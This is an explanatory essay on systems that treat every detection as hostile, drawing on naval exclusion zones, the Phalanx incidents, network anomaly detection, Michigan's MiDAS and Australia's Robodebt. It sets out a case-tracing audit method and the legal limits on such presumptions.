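# Systems That Treat Every Detection as Hostile, and How to Audit Them

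## What it means to treat every detection as hostile

Many systems watch for things that should not be there. A warship's radar detects aircraft over a stretch of sea, security software detects odd traffic on a company network, and a benefits agency's computer detects claims that disagree with an employer's wage records. Each detection shows the operator that something has turned up, but not its purpose. Some systems nevertheless work under a presumption of hostility, a written or built-in rule that whatever the system detects is a threat unless someone shows otherwise.

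The rule of treating every detection as hostile is older than computers. In early exclusion zones at sea, lookouts and captains did all the detecting. *Exclusion Zones in the Law of Armed Conflict at Sea* (Sivakumaran, 2016) starts its naval history in 1904, when Japan closed certain coastal waters to all vessels except those of its own army and navy, in most places only from sunset to sunrise. The navy could order a ship that broke the rule to leave by a set route, and could use force if the ship refused. When a Japanese warship found the French-flagged steamer Quang-nam in one of these areas, it captured her without attacking. By January 1917, being in a closed area had become reason enough to sink a ship. Germany was warning that it would sink all ships it met in the waters around Britain, France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, with a narrow exception for American merchant ships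 on a fixed route.

### The five parts, and two specimens

These systems share a common structure. Each watches a zone, which can be an area, a network or a population. Anything that comes into the zone is an entrant, whether a ship, a connection or a claim for money. A detector flags some entrants, and the system presumes that flagged entrants are hostile. It then responds, with anything from a log entry to a missile. The last part is a way for the entrant to rebut the presumption, though some systems lack one.

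Britain declared a rule of this kind in 1982, during its war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands. Hansard's *HC Deb 28 April 1982 vol 22 cc296-7W* (1982), part of the official record of Parliament, contains the text of the Total Exclusion Zone declaration. The zone was a circle with a radius of 200 nautical miles around the islands, in force from 11:00 GMT on 30 April. Britain would regard any ship or aircraft, military or civil, found inside it "without due authority from the MOD in London" as supporting the Argentine occupation. Any such ship or aircraft would "therefore be regarded as hostile" and would be liable to attack. Whether London had given permission was a matter of fact, but the declaration required no further evidence that a particular ship or aircraft was supporting the occupation or was hostile.

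From 12 April, an earlier British zone had covered the same circle but applied only to Argentine warships and naval auxiliaries. As Sivakumaran points out, the law of naval war already allowed attacks on those vessels, so the first zone did not rely on a presumption that vessels were hostile. Under the second zone, a vessel's mere presence in the circle was enough to make it a target.

The declaration made an exception only for those who got permission beforehand. It set out no procedure for a ship already inside to explain itself, although the words "liable to be attacked" left a commander free to hold fire. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 22 December 1982 vol 34 c604W* (1982), the Swiss government confirmed that the Argentine foreign ministry had the text by 17:10 local time on 28 April, less than two days before it took effect. Anyone could read this presumption and object to it, and the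 Prime Minister publicly announced the end of the zone in Hansard's *HC Deb 22 July 1982 vol 28 c235W* (1982).

Software can apply the same rule even if nobody has stated it. For example, a program may be able to mark a case "suspected" or "confirmed" but not "innocent". The presumption is then built into the list of possible results, which an approving official may never check.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency came close to treating every detection as hostile when it used software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find and decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' quarterly wage reports. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter,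 the software spread it evenly over thirteen weeks, so a person who had worked for one month and honestly claimed benefits for the next could appear to have earned wages while claiming. The software then sent a questionnaire. It made a finding of knowing and intentional misrepresentation against any claimant who did not reply within 10 days (14 on paper). It made the same finding against claimants who explained the payment by choosing "I needed the money", or who answered that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, even if they denied any intent to deceive. MiDAS had no programming that could establish whether a person had meant to mislead the agency.

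Claimants could avoid the automatic finding, since five of the eight multiple-choice answers did not trigger it. But a claimant who never saw the questionnaire was certain to receive the finding, and there were many reasons not to see it. The review reached back six years, to people who had long since stopped drawing benefits, and the software kept sending letters to addresses from which the post office had already returned mail.

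MiDAS was automated, but its deciding step used if-then rules, with no machine learning. Staff could also make fraud findings themselves, and the agency put the share that might have been fully automated at about 14.8 percent. The law professor Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that MiDAS accused people without any human involvement, but the plaintiffs in the court case began with a similar position and later abandoned it. When staff made the finding, they followed the same logic trees as the software, so applying the rule that silence means fraud led them to the same answer.

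### Three settings and the price of a mistake

Exclusion zones are the oldest setting and the one where a mistake can kill. Sivakumaran describes the Liberian tanker Hercules, which Argentine forces attacked some 500 miles off the Falklands while it was on a voyage unconnected with the war, though Argentina's declarations covered only British vessels. In the same conflict, on 6 June 1982, the British destroyer HMS Cardiff shot down a British Army helicopter, killing four soldiers. The ship's crew had detected the aircraft on radar, received no friendly identification signal, and judged from its speed and course that it was Argentine. The army had told its helicopters to keep their identification transmitters off because the signals interfered with its anti-aircraft batteries, and nobody had told the navy. The crew used no AI, but as with the unopened questionnaires in Michigan, they treated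 a missing response as evidence when it had an ordinary explanation.

In intrusion detection, the computer-security setting, the zone is a network or a set of machines, and the entrants are connections, files, logins and commands. Some detectors match traffic against signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known attacks. Others learn or define what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, which makes it very easy to treat the unusual as hostile. In the mildest arrangement, the software raises an alert and an analyst investigates. In a stricter one, it blocks the connection or locks the account by itself. A single wrong detection usually does little harm. It may take ten minutes of an analyst's time or lock an employee out until the help desk opens. But analysts who spend their days on false alerts start to skim them, and an occasional block cuts off something vital,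 such as a hospital's link to its laboratory.

In fraud screening, the zone is a population of claimants, customers or taxpayers, and a wrong detection becomes an accusation. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the Michigan case, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. Interest on such debts ran at one percent a month, and the agency could collect by taking tax refunds and wages. Gilman reports bankruptcies, lost homes and failed job applications among those accused. In the Netherlands, she writes, the tax authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of child care benefit fraud, using an algorithm that linked low income and ethnic minority background with fraud risk. The parents had to prove their innocence without being able to find out the basis for the accusations, and the authorities took more than 1,600 children from the affected families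 into foster care. Because these harms build up over years, there is in principle time to correct a mistake, unlike in the case of a helicopter crew.

### Detecting, classifying and responding

Everyday terms such as "threat detected" combine three steps: detecting that an entrant is there, classifying what it is, and responding to it. The presumption of hostility is part of classification, and when people don't separate the steps, it is hard to see that anyone classified the entrant.

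The Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles, separates detection from classification. A search radar measures the position, speed and heading of a nearby object. A computer then tests whether the object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. If it passes, the gun either fires or recommends firing, depending on how the operator has set it. No test checks whose object it is, and the system cannot read friend-or-foe signals, so "target" here means anything whose motion passes the tests. In February 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fixed on a cloud of chaff (material that ships release to confuse incoming missiles) from the nearby battleship USS Missouri. It fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody was hurt. The radar had correctly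 detected something, but the classification was wrong, and automatic mode did not require an operator to approve firing.

A designer can add a confirming check, which is a further test between detection and response. Such a check can make even a strong suspicion tolerable. Early in the First World War, Britain treated every neutral fishing boat in certain zones as a suspected minelayer, but its rule was to sink a boat only if it caught that boat in the act.

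Different people or systems can also carry out the steps. In Cahoo's case, the first sign came from her former employer, who told the agency that she had left her job voluntarily. An examiner then opened a fraud file. The software posted the questionnaire, and the finding of fraud was based on her failure to answer it. An auditor who tested only the wage-matching software would not have learned how the agency reached its conclusion.

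### Refusing entry is a different act

"Default deny", a standard rule in computer security, resembles a presumption of hostility. An administrator lists the connections, programs or users that may come in, and the system refuses everything else. A firewall, which filters traffic between networks, commonly ends its list of rules with an instruction to drop whatever no earlier rule has allowed. The sender may be an attacker, a customer who mistyped an address or a printer with the wrong settings, and the firewall blocks them all because nobody has authorised them.

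Suppose the company goes further and reports the sender's address to a shared blocklist, or suspends the employee whose laptop made the connection. It now needs to believe something about the entrant, and the entrant is harmed if that belief is false. Two questions distinguish this from simply refusing entry. The first is whether the operator's reason still holds if the entrant turns out to be innocent. An innocent entrant can still be missing from the list, but it can't be an attacker. The second is whether the entrant is worse off than if it had never approached. A dropped connection doesn't make the sender worse off, but a penalty or a missile does.

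The second question is also a check on default deny, because refusal can do harm. Refusing a benefit payment badly hurts someone who depends on it, even if no one has accused them of anything. In such a case, the operator must justify the refusal much as it would have to justify a penalty.

By this test, Japan's 1904 ordinance was mostly default deny, since its first response to an unauthorised ship was an order to leave. The 1982 declaration also required permission, but in the same sentence it classed anything unauthorised as hostile. The discussion of justification covers whether international law permits that. Michigan's agency often could not have simply refused payment, because many of the claimants it questioned had already stopped drawing benefits. The software went directly to restitution and a penalty.

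### Four rates

Working out how often the presumption is right requires four quantities that people often confuse. The invented counts below are for a system that watches 10,000 entrants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all entrants that are hostile, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent. The detection rate is the share of hostile entrants that the system flags, 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent entrants that the system flags, 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent. The hostile share of detections, also called precision or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged entrants that are hostile, 90 of 585, or about 15 percent.

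A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as catching 90 percent of attackers, but a person it flags still has about an 85 percent chance of being innocent. Treating every detection as hostile means acting as if 100 percent of flagged people were hostile. An approving official therefore needs a fourth number, the actual share of flagged people who are hostile, which is calculated later from the other three.

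Michigan has real figures of this kind. Gilman cites a review of more than 22,000 MiDAS fraud determinations that found 93 percent did not involve fraud, so the hostile share was about 7 percent among the cases reviewed. That share may not hold for the rest of the more than 40,000 accusations she counts. The detection rate cannot be estimated from this review, because it covered only flagged cases, not the fraud that the system missed.

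The base rate behind a system is often an assumption that nobody has checked. Gilman quotes a Dutch parliamentary investigation that criticised officials for assuming that eighty percent of child care benefit recipients were fraudsters. If that had been true, most flags would have been right, and a rule that treated flagged parents as guilty would have seemed reasonable.

### What learned detectors change

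A presumption of hostility needs no AI. A landmine is the simplest example. Its zone is the ground around it and its detector is a fuse. It responds at once, and the person who steps on it has no way to rebut the presumption. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once a person has activated them, select and strike targets without further human intervention, by matching sensor readings to a general "target profile". It therefore counts mines among them. Autonomous weapons may use machine learning but need not. Armed forces have mostly limited them to targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator able to intervene. Those limits are much of what makes the presumption safe, because they keep innocent entrants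 out of the zone.

Machine learning widens what a system can detect. A wage cross-match can flag only people whose wage records conflict with their claims. A model trained on past cases can score every claim on dozens of details as it arrives, and pick up patterns that no one thought to write down. Even simple automation increases detections, though. Gilman reports that after Michigan switched to MiDAS, suspected fraud rose five-fold in one year and the penalties the state collected went from $3 million a year to $69 million.

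Opacity is the more distinctive change. Once MiDAS came before a court, the judge could list the exact answers that produced a finding of fraud, and anyone could see that "I needed the money" is not an admission of fraud. A learned model has no such list. It computes a score from many weighted inputs, and even its operators may be unable to explain a particular flag. Gilman argues that this leaves accused claimants with nothing definite to contest. The ICRC has the same concern about weapons, and also worries that a system that keeps learning after activation may apply force in circumstances its user did not foresee.

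## Finding where a system makes the presumption

The presumption sits in a different place in a fuse, a list of rules and a learned model, but an auditor can look for it in all three by following one real detection from the sensor to whatever finally happened to the entrant. At every handover, the auditor notes the entrant's label before and after, and any new evidence that arrived in between. Often the label gets stronger while the evidence stays the same, as when "income discrepancy" becomes "overpayment" and then "debt". Each such change turns "detected" into "hostile" or moves it a step closer. There may be several of these points, and the engineers may know only about the one in the software.

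Case files are better than design documents for finding where a system presumes hostility, because they show what the system did rather than what its designers intended. The auditor should trace the cases of at least two innocent entrants, one who answered the system's questions and one who did not, because the silent one will run into defaults that the other never reaches.

1. The evidence the detector needs. Write down what it measures or compares, then list the innocent things that would give the same reading.
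2. The classes it can assign. Look at the values that the database will accept, since a manual may describe an "unknown" or "innocent" result that the software cannot record.
3. The default when time runs out or nobody replies. This includes breakdowns, such as a returned letter or a lost data link.
4. Reuse of the flag. Other systems may copy it and treat it as a finding. Check whether the original doubt travels with the copy, and whether a later correction does.
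5. The burden of proof. Find out who has to produce evidence, whether they are likely to have it, and what happens to them while they look.

### A munition that attacks radars

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Some home in on radar. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, detects radar transmissions and dives at the source of one that fits its stored descriptions. This doesn't need machine learning, because different types of radar send out pulses of different frequency, length and spacing, and ordinary software can compare those measurements with a list.

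The list holds what the ICRC calls target profiles. A profile describes a type of object, such as a type of military vehicle, rather than a particular one, by features such as its shape, its heat or radar signature, or its speed and direction. For the radar-seeking munition, the profile is a pattern of pulses.

The munition's antenna receives radar pulses, and its software measures them and checks whether they match a radar type on its list. If they match, the munition dives. It measures only the signal, not who owns the radar or who is in the building next to it. People decided before launch to treat any radar of that type as an enemy radar, when one of them put the type on the list and another chose where and when the munition would operate.

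The ICRC also holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. It rejects describing the weapon as making a "decision", because the decision to launch is always a human one. The person who launches therefore has to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the munition is in the air. By contrast, a pilot who picks out one radar site and fires a missile that homes on it has judged that particular site, and the ICRC excludes this kind of locking on to a chosen target from its definition of autonomous weapons.

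Military radars are among the easier targets to presume hostile. The ICRC counts them, along with tanks and warships, as military objectives "by nature", so their status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. Other objects are legitimate targets only because of how they are used. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a target only while it does so, and a target profile for the utility trucks that soldiers drive will also fit the trucks of fleeing families. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon that relies on a target profile without knowing what else in the area could trigger it.

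The evidence needs to show which transmitters besides the enemy's would match the profile in this area during these hours. A neutral neighbour or an ally may have bought the same model, and a military-type transmitter may be guiding civilian flights. That depends on the zone as much as on the munition, so the answer cannot be found in a manufacturer's test report.

The munition has two classes, and neither is "unknown". If nothing matches before the fuel runs out, the default is to self-destruct, return to base or fall somewhere in the zone, depending on the model and its settings. The auditor should record which applies. The crew of an innocent radar cannot contest a match, and could escape only by switching the radar off, which they have no reason to think they need to do.

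Where there is doubt about a person, or about an object normally used for civilian purposes, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes the opposite presumption, that the person or object is civilian. A profile can't represent this doubt. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. In sensor readings, those movements may look like a soldier shouldering a weapon to fire. Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and limits the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature.

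### Anomaly detectors and the closed world

The radar munition ignores everything that isn't on its list of enemies. An anomaly detector, which has no such list, uses a model of normal activity and flags whatever doesn't fit it.

Suppose a company installs new backup software, and at two the next morning a laptop in its accounts department sends four gigabytes to an outside server. The detector gives the transfer a high score because it differs from what that laptop usually sends. The alert is titled "possible data theft". The ticketing software files it as a security incident, a rule locks the account of anyone with a serious open incident, and an automatic email tells the employee's manager. The only evidence throughout is that this laptop does not usually send that much at that hour.

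The label got stronger three times, and the first was the most important. Whoever wrote the alert's title changed "unusual" to "possible theft", probably months earlier and for every future alert of that type.

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) explained why this step is tempting but weak. They asked why hardly any network operators used machine learning to find attacks, even though researchers had published a great deal on the method. Part of their answer was that machine learning is best at recognising more of what it has already seen, whereas an intrusion detector of this kind has to find what it has not seen. Designers get round the problem by training on normal traffic alone and treating everything else as an attack. Data-mining textbooks call this the closed-world assumption, which holds that the examples cover one class completely, so anything outside them must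 belong to the other class.

No collection of normal network traffic is ever complete, so a network is not a closed world. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that even inside one network, the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can vary enormously over short periods. Much of what a detector flags as strange is therefore harmless activity that was missing from the training data. Hostile activity can also look normal, as when an intruder logs in with a stolen password at nine in the morning. If an intruder was already active during training, the detector has learned the intrusion as normal.

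They also described a semantic gap between the detector's output and what the operator needs. The detector measures how far activity is from the usual, but even an accurate measurement does not tell the operator whether someone is attacking.

They still saw a use for machine learning in narrower jobs. They advised naming the attack to look for, explaining why the chosen measurements would reveal it, and then examining what the detector actually picks up. Their example of a success was spam filtering, which works because the filter learns from plenty of both spam and ordinary mail. An auditor can therefore quickly check what a detector was trained on. A detector trained on both hostile and normal activity has at least some evidence of what hostile entrants look like, but one trained only on normal activity has none, so every "malicious" label it gives comes from the presumption.

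The wide use of machine learning in commercial security products is consistent with Sommer and Paxson's paper. Many of these products classify files after training on large collections of both malware and harmless software, an approach they considered sound. The weakness they described remains in products that score users and machines on how unusual they are.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found similar evidence in *99% False Positives*, which surveyed and interviewed staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks. The staff attributed most of their false alarms to what the paper calls benign triggers, meaning that the detector correctly identified what it was built to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation in that organisation, as with the backup software. Better sensors would not remove such alarms, because the missing evidence is local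 knowledge, which might be in a maintenance calendar or an administrator's head.

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, have begun to take over the stage between the alert and the response, though the extent varied in 2025. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq et al., 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding a command or wording a message, and they kept the verdict for themselves. In March 2025 Microsoft announced an agent that does give verdicts. It sorts the emails that employees report as phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or money), closes the ones it classes as false alarms and leaves the rest for an analyst. Automatic blocking is a separate function and need not involve a language model. Microsoft's Defender software, for example,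 can disable a user's account or isolate a machine when it combines several signals into a high-confidence finding of an attack.

For the trace, the auditor mainly needs to know whether a triage agent gathers new evidence. It can do so by looking up the maintenance calendar, checking which program opened the connection and asking the employee. An agent that receives only the alert can still write a fluent account of why a transfer at two in the morning suggests theft. If it then marks the ticket "confirmed malicious", the next person to open the ticket may take that for independent confirmation, although the agent has only processed the same measurement again. The auditor should compare the agent's logged inputs with the original alert.

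The list of verdicts also matters. An agent that must answer "malicious" or "benign" will give one of those answers even when it can't tell, so it needs a third verdict that sends the case to a person. It also needs a stated default for when it crashes or runs out of time. An agent that closes alerts by itself can make the opposite presumption, that whatever it can't explain is harmless, so an audit of it has to follow some closed alerts too.

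### Robodebt, from a tax record to a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for the system that Australia's Department of Human Services used from July 2015 to November 2019 to look for social security overpayments. Its central step was an arithmetic division, and it used no machine learning.

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which recipients reported as they went. The tax office held wage figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) describes how the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported. For a full year, that meant dividing by 26. Michigan's MiDAS did much the same with quarterly wages.

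For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income in each of those 13 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income she reported | None (no claim) | A$0 |
| Income the system assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
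| Apparent undeclared income | None (no claim) | A$1,000 |

She appears to have hidden A$13,000 over 13 fortnights. The size of the debt depends on how quickly the benefit shrinks as income rises. If a simplified benefit paid A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would cut the payment by A$450. Over the 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$5,850, out of the A$6,500 she had received and was entitled to.

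Both records the system compared were correct, and the mismatch came entirely from the division. The system also assumed too little income for the months when she was working, but she had claimed nothing then, so that error gave her no credit. If the employer's return had said that the job ended in December and the system had used that date, it would have divided by 13 and found no mismatch.

Only people with a steady wage were safe from this. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to the senior officials and the minister responsible that many recipients have casual or intermittent work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who reported to the later public inquiry, noted on the Austaxpolicy site that averaging was especially likely to go wrong for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The innocent causes of a mismatch were common among people who need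 benefits, so the evidence check alone would have been enough to stop the scheme.

The next point in the trace is the letter asking the recipient to explain the discrepancy. Press reports at the turn of 2017 put the number at about 20,000 letters a week, whereas staff had earlier made about 20,000 such checks a year. According to the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), failure to explain the discrepancy led to a determination that the person owed a debt. The system moved from "detected" to "hostile" at this step, although the only new information since the division was that the recipient had not replied.

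In *Robodebt*, the public administration scholar Moynihan describes how easily people fell into that default. The agency sent letters to whatever address it had on file. The letters did not state the period in question, the documents needed or a phone number to call. Recipients had to answer on a website, where a long legal text ended in a button marked "Next". Text at the bottom explained that clicking it meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay. Many people clicked it to find out how to object. By Moynihan's account, the system recorded acceptance both from people who did nothing and from people who were trying to contest the debt.

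The averaging calculation that had produced a discrepancy and then a debt now also produced an offence. To add a penalty, the department had to find that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry set up by the government in 2022, found that internal legal advice seemed to have assumed the breach from the debt. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", since averaging could not prove even the debt, and a penalty needed stronger evidence.

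The government then acted on the result by taking money from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts, and it passed some debts to private collection agencies. A collector who receives a file marked "debt" has no reason to ask how it was calculated. The burden of proof was on the benefit recipient throughout, even though the department was making the claim.

The people who approved the scheme could have missed all of this. Beach quotes the Royal Commission's account of how the scheme reached the Cabinet. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The March 2015 proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the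 new matching.

#### The courts and the settlements

During the class action, which began in November 2019, the Commonwealth (Australia's federal government) admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data. In June 2021 Murphy declared that a debt decision was invalid if the department had relied on the tax data alone and had no evidence that the person earned at a constant rate. The Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million, and saw little evidence that ministers or officials had actually known that the system was unlawful.

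The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, made public many thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not had in 2021. These documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who harm people while knowing that they are acting unlawfully, or not caring whether they are. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Up to A$475 million of the new amount is compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People who had repaid money can choose a fixed A$1,750 or an individual assessment. Beach did not decide the misfeasance claim, because the case never went to trial.

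SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds what the scheme's whole package was meant to save. The court expected the fixed payments to be finished by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. In August, Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the company that financed the litigation was appealing over its share.

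The government unlawfully asserted debts against the 433,000 people, but some of them had been overpaid. The 2026 settlement has a category for people whose debts the department later recalculated by a proper method and found to be at least as large as the sum it had collected. The scheme was unlawful for them as well, because the department had not shown that they owed money when it demanded payment. The Royal Commission's summary was that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", which Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the Commission's report was released.

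### The one-page record

A trace is of little use if it stays in the auditor's notes, so the auditor should summarize it on a single page that an approving official can read in five minutes, with the case files attached. For Robodebt, the page would look like this.

| Entry | Robodebt |
|---|---|
| Zone and entrants | Past and present recipients of income-tested benefits |
| Evidence the detector uses | Tax office wage total, spread evenly, against fortnightly reports |
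| Innocent causes of the same reading | Casual, seasonal or part-year work; study; losing a job |
| Classes available | Discrepancy or no discrepancy; "explained" only if the person supplies proof |
| Points where the label strengthens without new evidence | Discrepancy to debt; debt to failure to report |
| Default on silence or failure | The person owes the debt |
| Who reuses the flag | Debt collectors; staff who withhold tax refunds and benefits |
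| Who must prove what | The recipient must account for past income, fortnight by fortnight |
| Automation and AI | Automated matching and debt-raising; no machine learning |
| Who approved the presumption, and on what document | Cabinet, on a proposal that did not mention averaging |

Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would make such a page easier to complete. The commission wanted agencies to document the basis and data sources for the assumptions behind any compliance measure, to write the rules for excluding people into the technical specification, and to open business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also wanted agencies to hold off collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows them to continue. The auditor can add a line to the page for what happens to the entrant between the flag and the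 answer.

The last entry in the table may be the hardest to fill in. For each point where the label strengthens, the auditor should ask who approved the change and which document they saw. In the laptop example, the answer might be a contractor who chose a title for an alert. If no one can name the approver, the auditor should note that on the page, and the system's owner should either adopt the presumption in writing or remove it before anyone argues about accuracy.

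## Deciding whether the presumption can be justified

An owner who adopts the presumption in writing has to give a reason for it, and some reasons are defensible. Naval examples are the easiest to follow because navies have had the most practice stating these reasons.

### The case its defenders make

A published warning changes which ships enter a zone. Suppose 1,000 ships a month cross a stretch of water and ten of them work for the enemy. A navy then announces that it will treat any ship it finds there as hostile. If 980 of the 990 innocent captains choose another route and all ten enemy ships keep coming, the hostile share of ships in the zone rises from 1 percent to 50 percent, with no improvement in the navy's radar. A captain who has read the notice and has another route has good reason to stay out, so entering anyway is some evidence of hostility.

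Even though 99 percent of innocent captains obeyed the warning in this example, a ship in the zone is still as likely to be innocent as hostile. The ten innocent captains who entered may have had a broken radio, a failing engine or a home port inside the zone. A warning helps only if it reaches people and they have somewhere else to go, and a navy that relies on one should be able to show that both were true.

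The presumption may also be justified when there is too little time to investigate a detection. A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile beyond the horizon, whose distance in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights in metres of the antenna and the missile. With an antenna 16 metres up and a missile skimming the sea at 4 metres, that is about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the distance in a little over 80 seconds, and one flying at 700 metres a second in about 35. A gun that reaches 1.5 kilometres has the slower missile in range for five seconds, which is too short for any crew to investigate.

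Defenders also point out that failing to fire at a real threat can do far more harm than firing at a false detection. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft approached the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Iraq was not at war with the United States, the crew did not treat the aircraft as a threat in time, and they had left the ship's Phalanx gun in standby. Two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. If the gun had been in automatic mode and fired at nothing, the navy would have lost some ammunition.

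If missing an attacker does harm M and a mistaken shot does harm F, shooting does less expected harm whenever the probability that the entrant is hostile exceeds F / (F + M). If a missile hit is 1,000 times worse than a wasted burst of fire, the crew should shoot at anything with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being a missile, which is close to shooting at every detection.

The result depends heavily on F, though. In July 1988, in the same waters, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's automated radar system had tracked the aircraft correctly, but the crew misidentified it, partly because it did not answer radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. If the harm from a mistaken shot is 290 deaths and the harm from a missed attack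 is the Stark's 37, the probability of an attack needed to justify shooting rises to 89 percent. This calculation counts only deaths and assumes that a shot always stops the attack, but it shows how quickly the argument from comparing harms can reverse.

Finally, an incoming missile can safely be presumed hostile because of its type and course together, since few things fly low and fast straight at a warship by accident. Defenders of the presumption claim that nobody needs to establish the intent behind a missile, because missiles, like tanks and warships, are military objectives "by nature". But that legal term describes the kind of object, not whose it is, and an ally's destroyer is as much a warship as an enemy's.

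### Why Phalanx is the easy case

All these arguments apply to close-in ship defences. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a study of the law on checking targets, reports that more than twenty other states have adopted the American Phalanx gun. The gun can search, track, judge the threat, fire and assess the result without operator input during the engagement, and it needs no machine learning.

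The main justification for the presumption is that the ship's gun has fixed limits on the speed and course of its targets. These limits exclude nearly everything innocent that flies, because airliners and helicopters do not normally approach a ship on that kind of path. The gun's range is short, so it covers only a small zone that moves with the ship. An operator can put the gun in automatic mode when an attack looks likely and switch it back afterwards. Missiles have no crew, so mistakenly shooting one down kills nobody aboard.

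American policy treats this kind of weapon as a special case. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts human-supervised systems that protect a crewed ship or base from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects, not people.

Even so, whether the presumption is justified depends on the ship's situation as much as on the gun. The Phalanx on USS Jarrett hit USS Missouri because Missouri, a friendly ship, and its chaff were inside the area the gun was defending. There would be almost no justification for leaving the same gun in automatic mode in a harbour beside an airport. Approving Phalanx therefore means little unless the approval also covers where and when the crew may use automatic mode.

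### What a zone can and cannot do in law

The law of naval war has never fully accepted entering a zone as a reason to sink a ship. The leading decision is the 1946 Nuremberg judgment against Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. Among other charges, prosecutors accused him of ordering U-boats to sink merchant ships without warning. The London Protocol of 1936 forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship before putting the people aboard in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

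The tribunal would not convict Dönitz over the armed British merchant ships. Britain had given them guns, sailed many of them under naval escort, told them to report U-boats by radio and ordered them to ram when they could, so they had taken part in the fighting. But the tribunal held that the order to sink neutral ships on sight inside Germany's proclaimed zones was unlawful. Those ships had only been present in the zones, and the states that signed the protocol had made no exception for such zones, even though they knew both sides had used them in the First World War.

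The Nuremberg tribunal then declined to lengthen Dönitz's sentence on that account. He received ten years for other crimes. The British Admiralty had announced in May 1940 that it would sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the American admiral Chester Nimitz had stated in writing that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Defenders of exclusion zones can point to the lack of punishment, but the tribunal withheld it out of fairness to a defendant whose enemies had done the same, and its ruling on the neutral ships still stands.

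The *San Remo Manual* of 1994 puts that ruling in modern terms. Naval officers and lawyers wrote it to restate the law of war at sea, and it binds no state, though navies consult it. Its central rule on zones is that the same body of law applies inside and outside them. A navy that declares a zone must keep its size, duration and restrictions within what military necessity strictly requires, publish the limits, and leave neutral ships safe passage where the zone would cut them off from a port. Under a similar rule in the US Navy's handbook for commanders, a protected ship keeps its protection when it crosses "an imaginary line drawn in the ocean".

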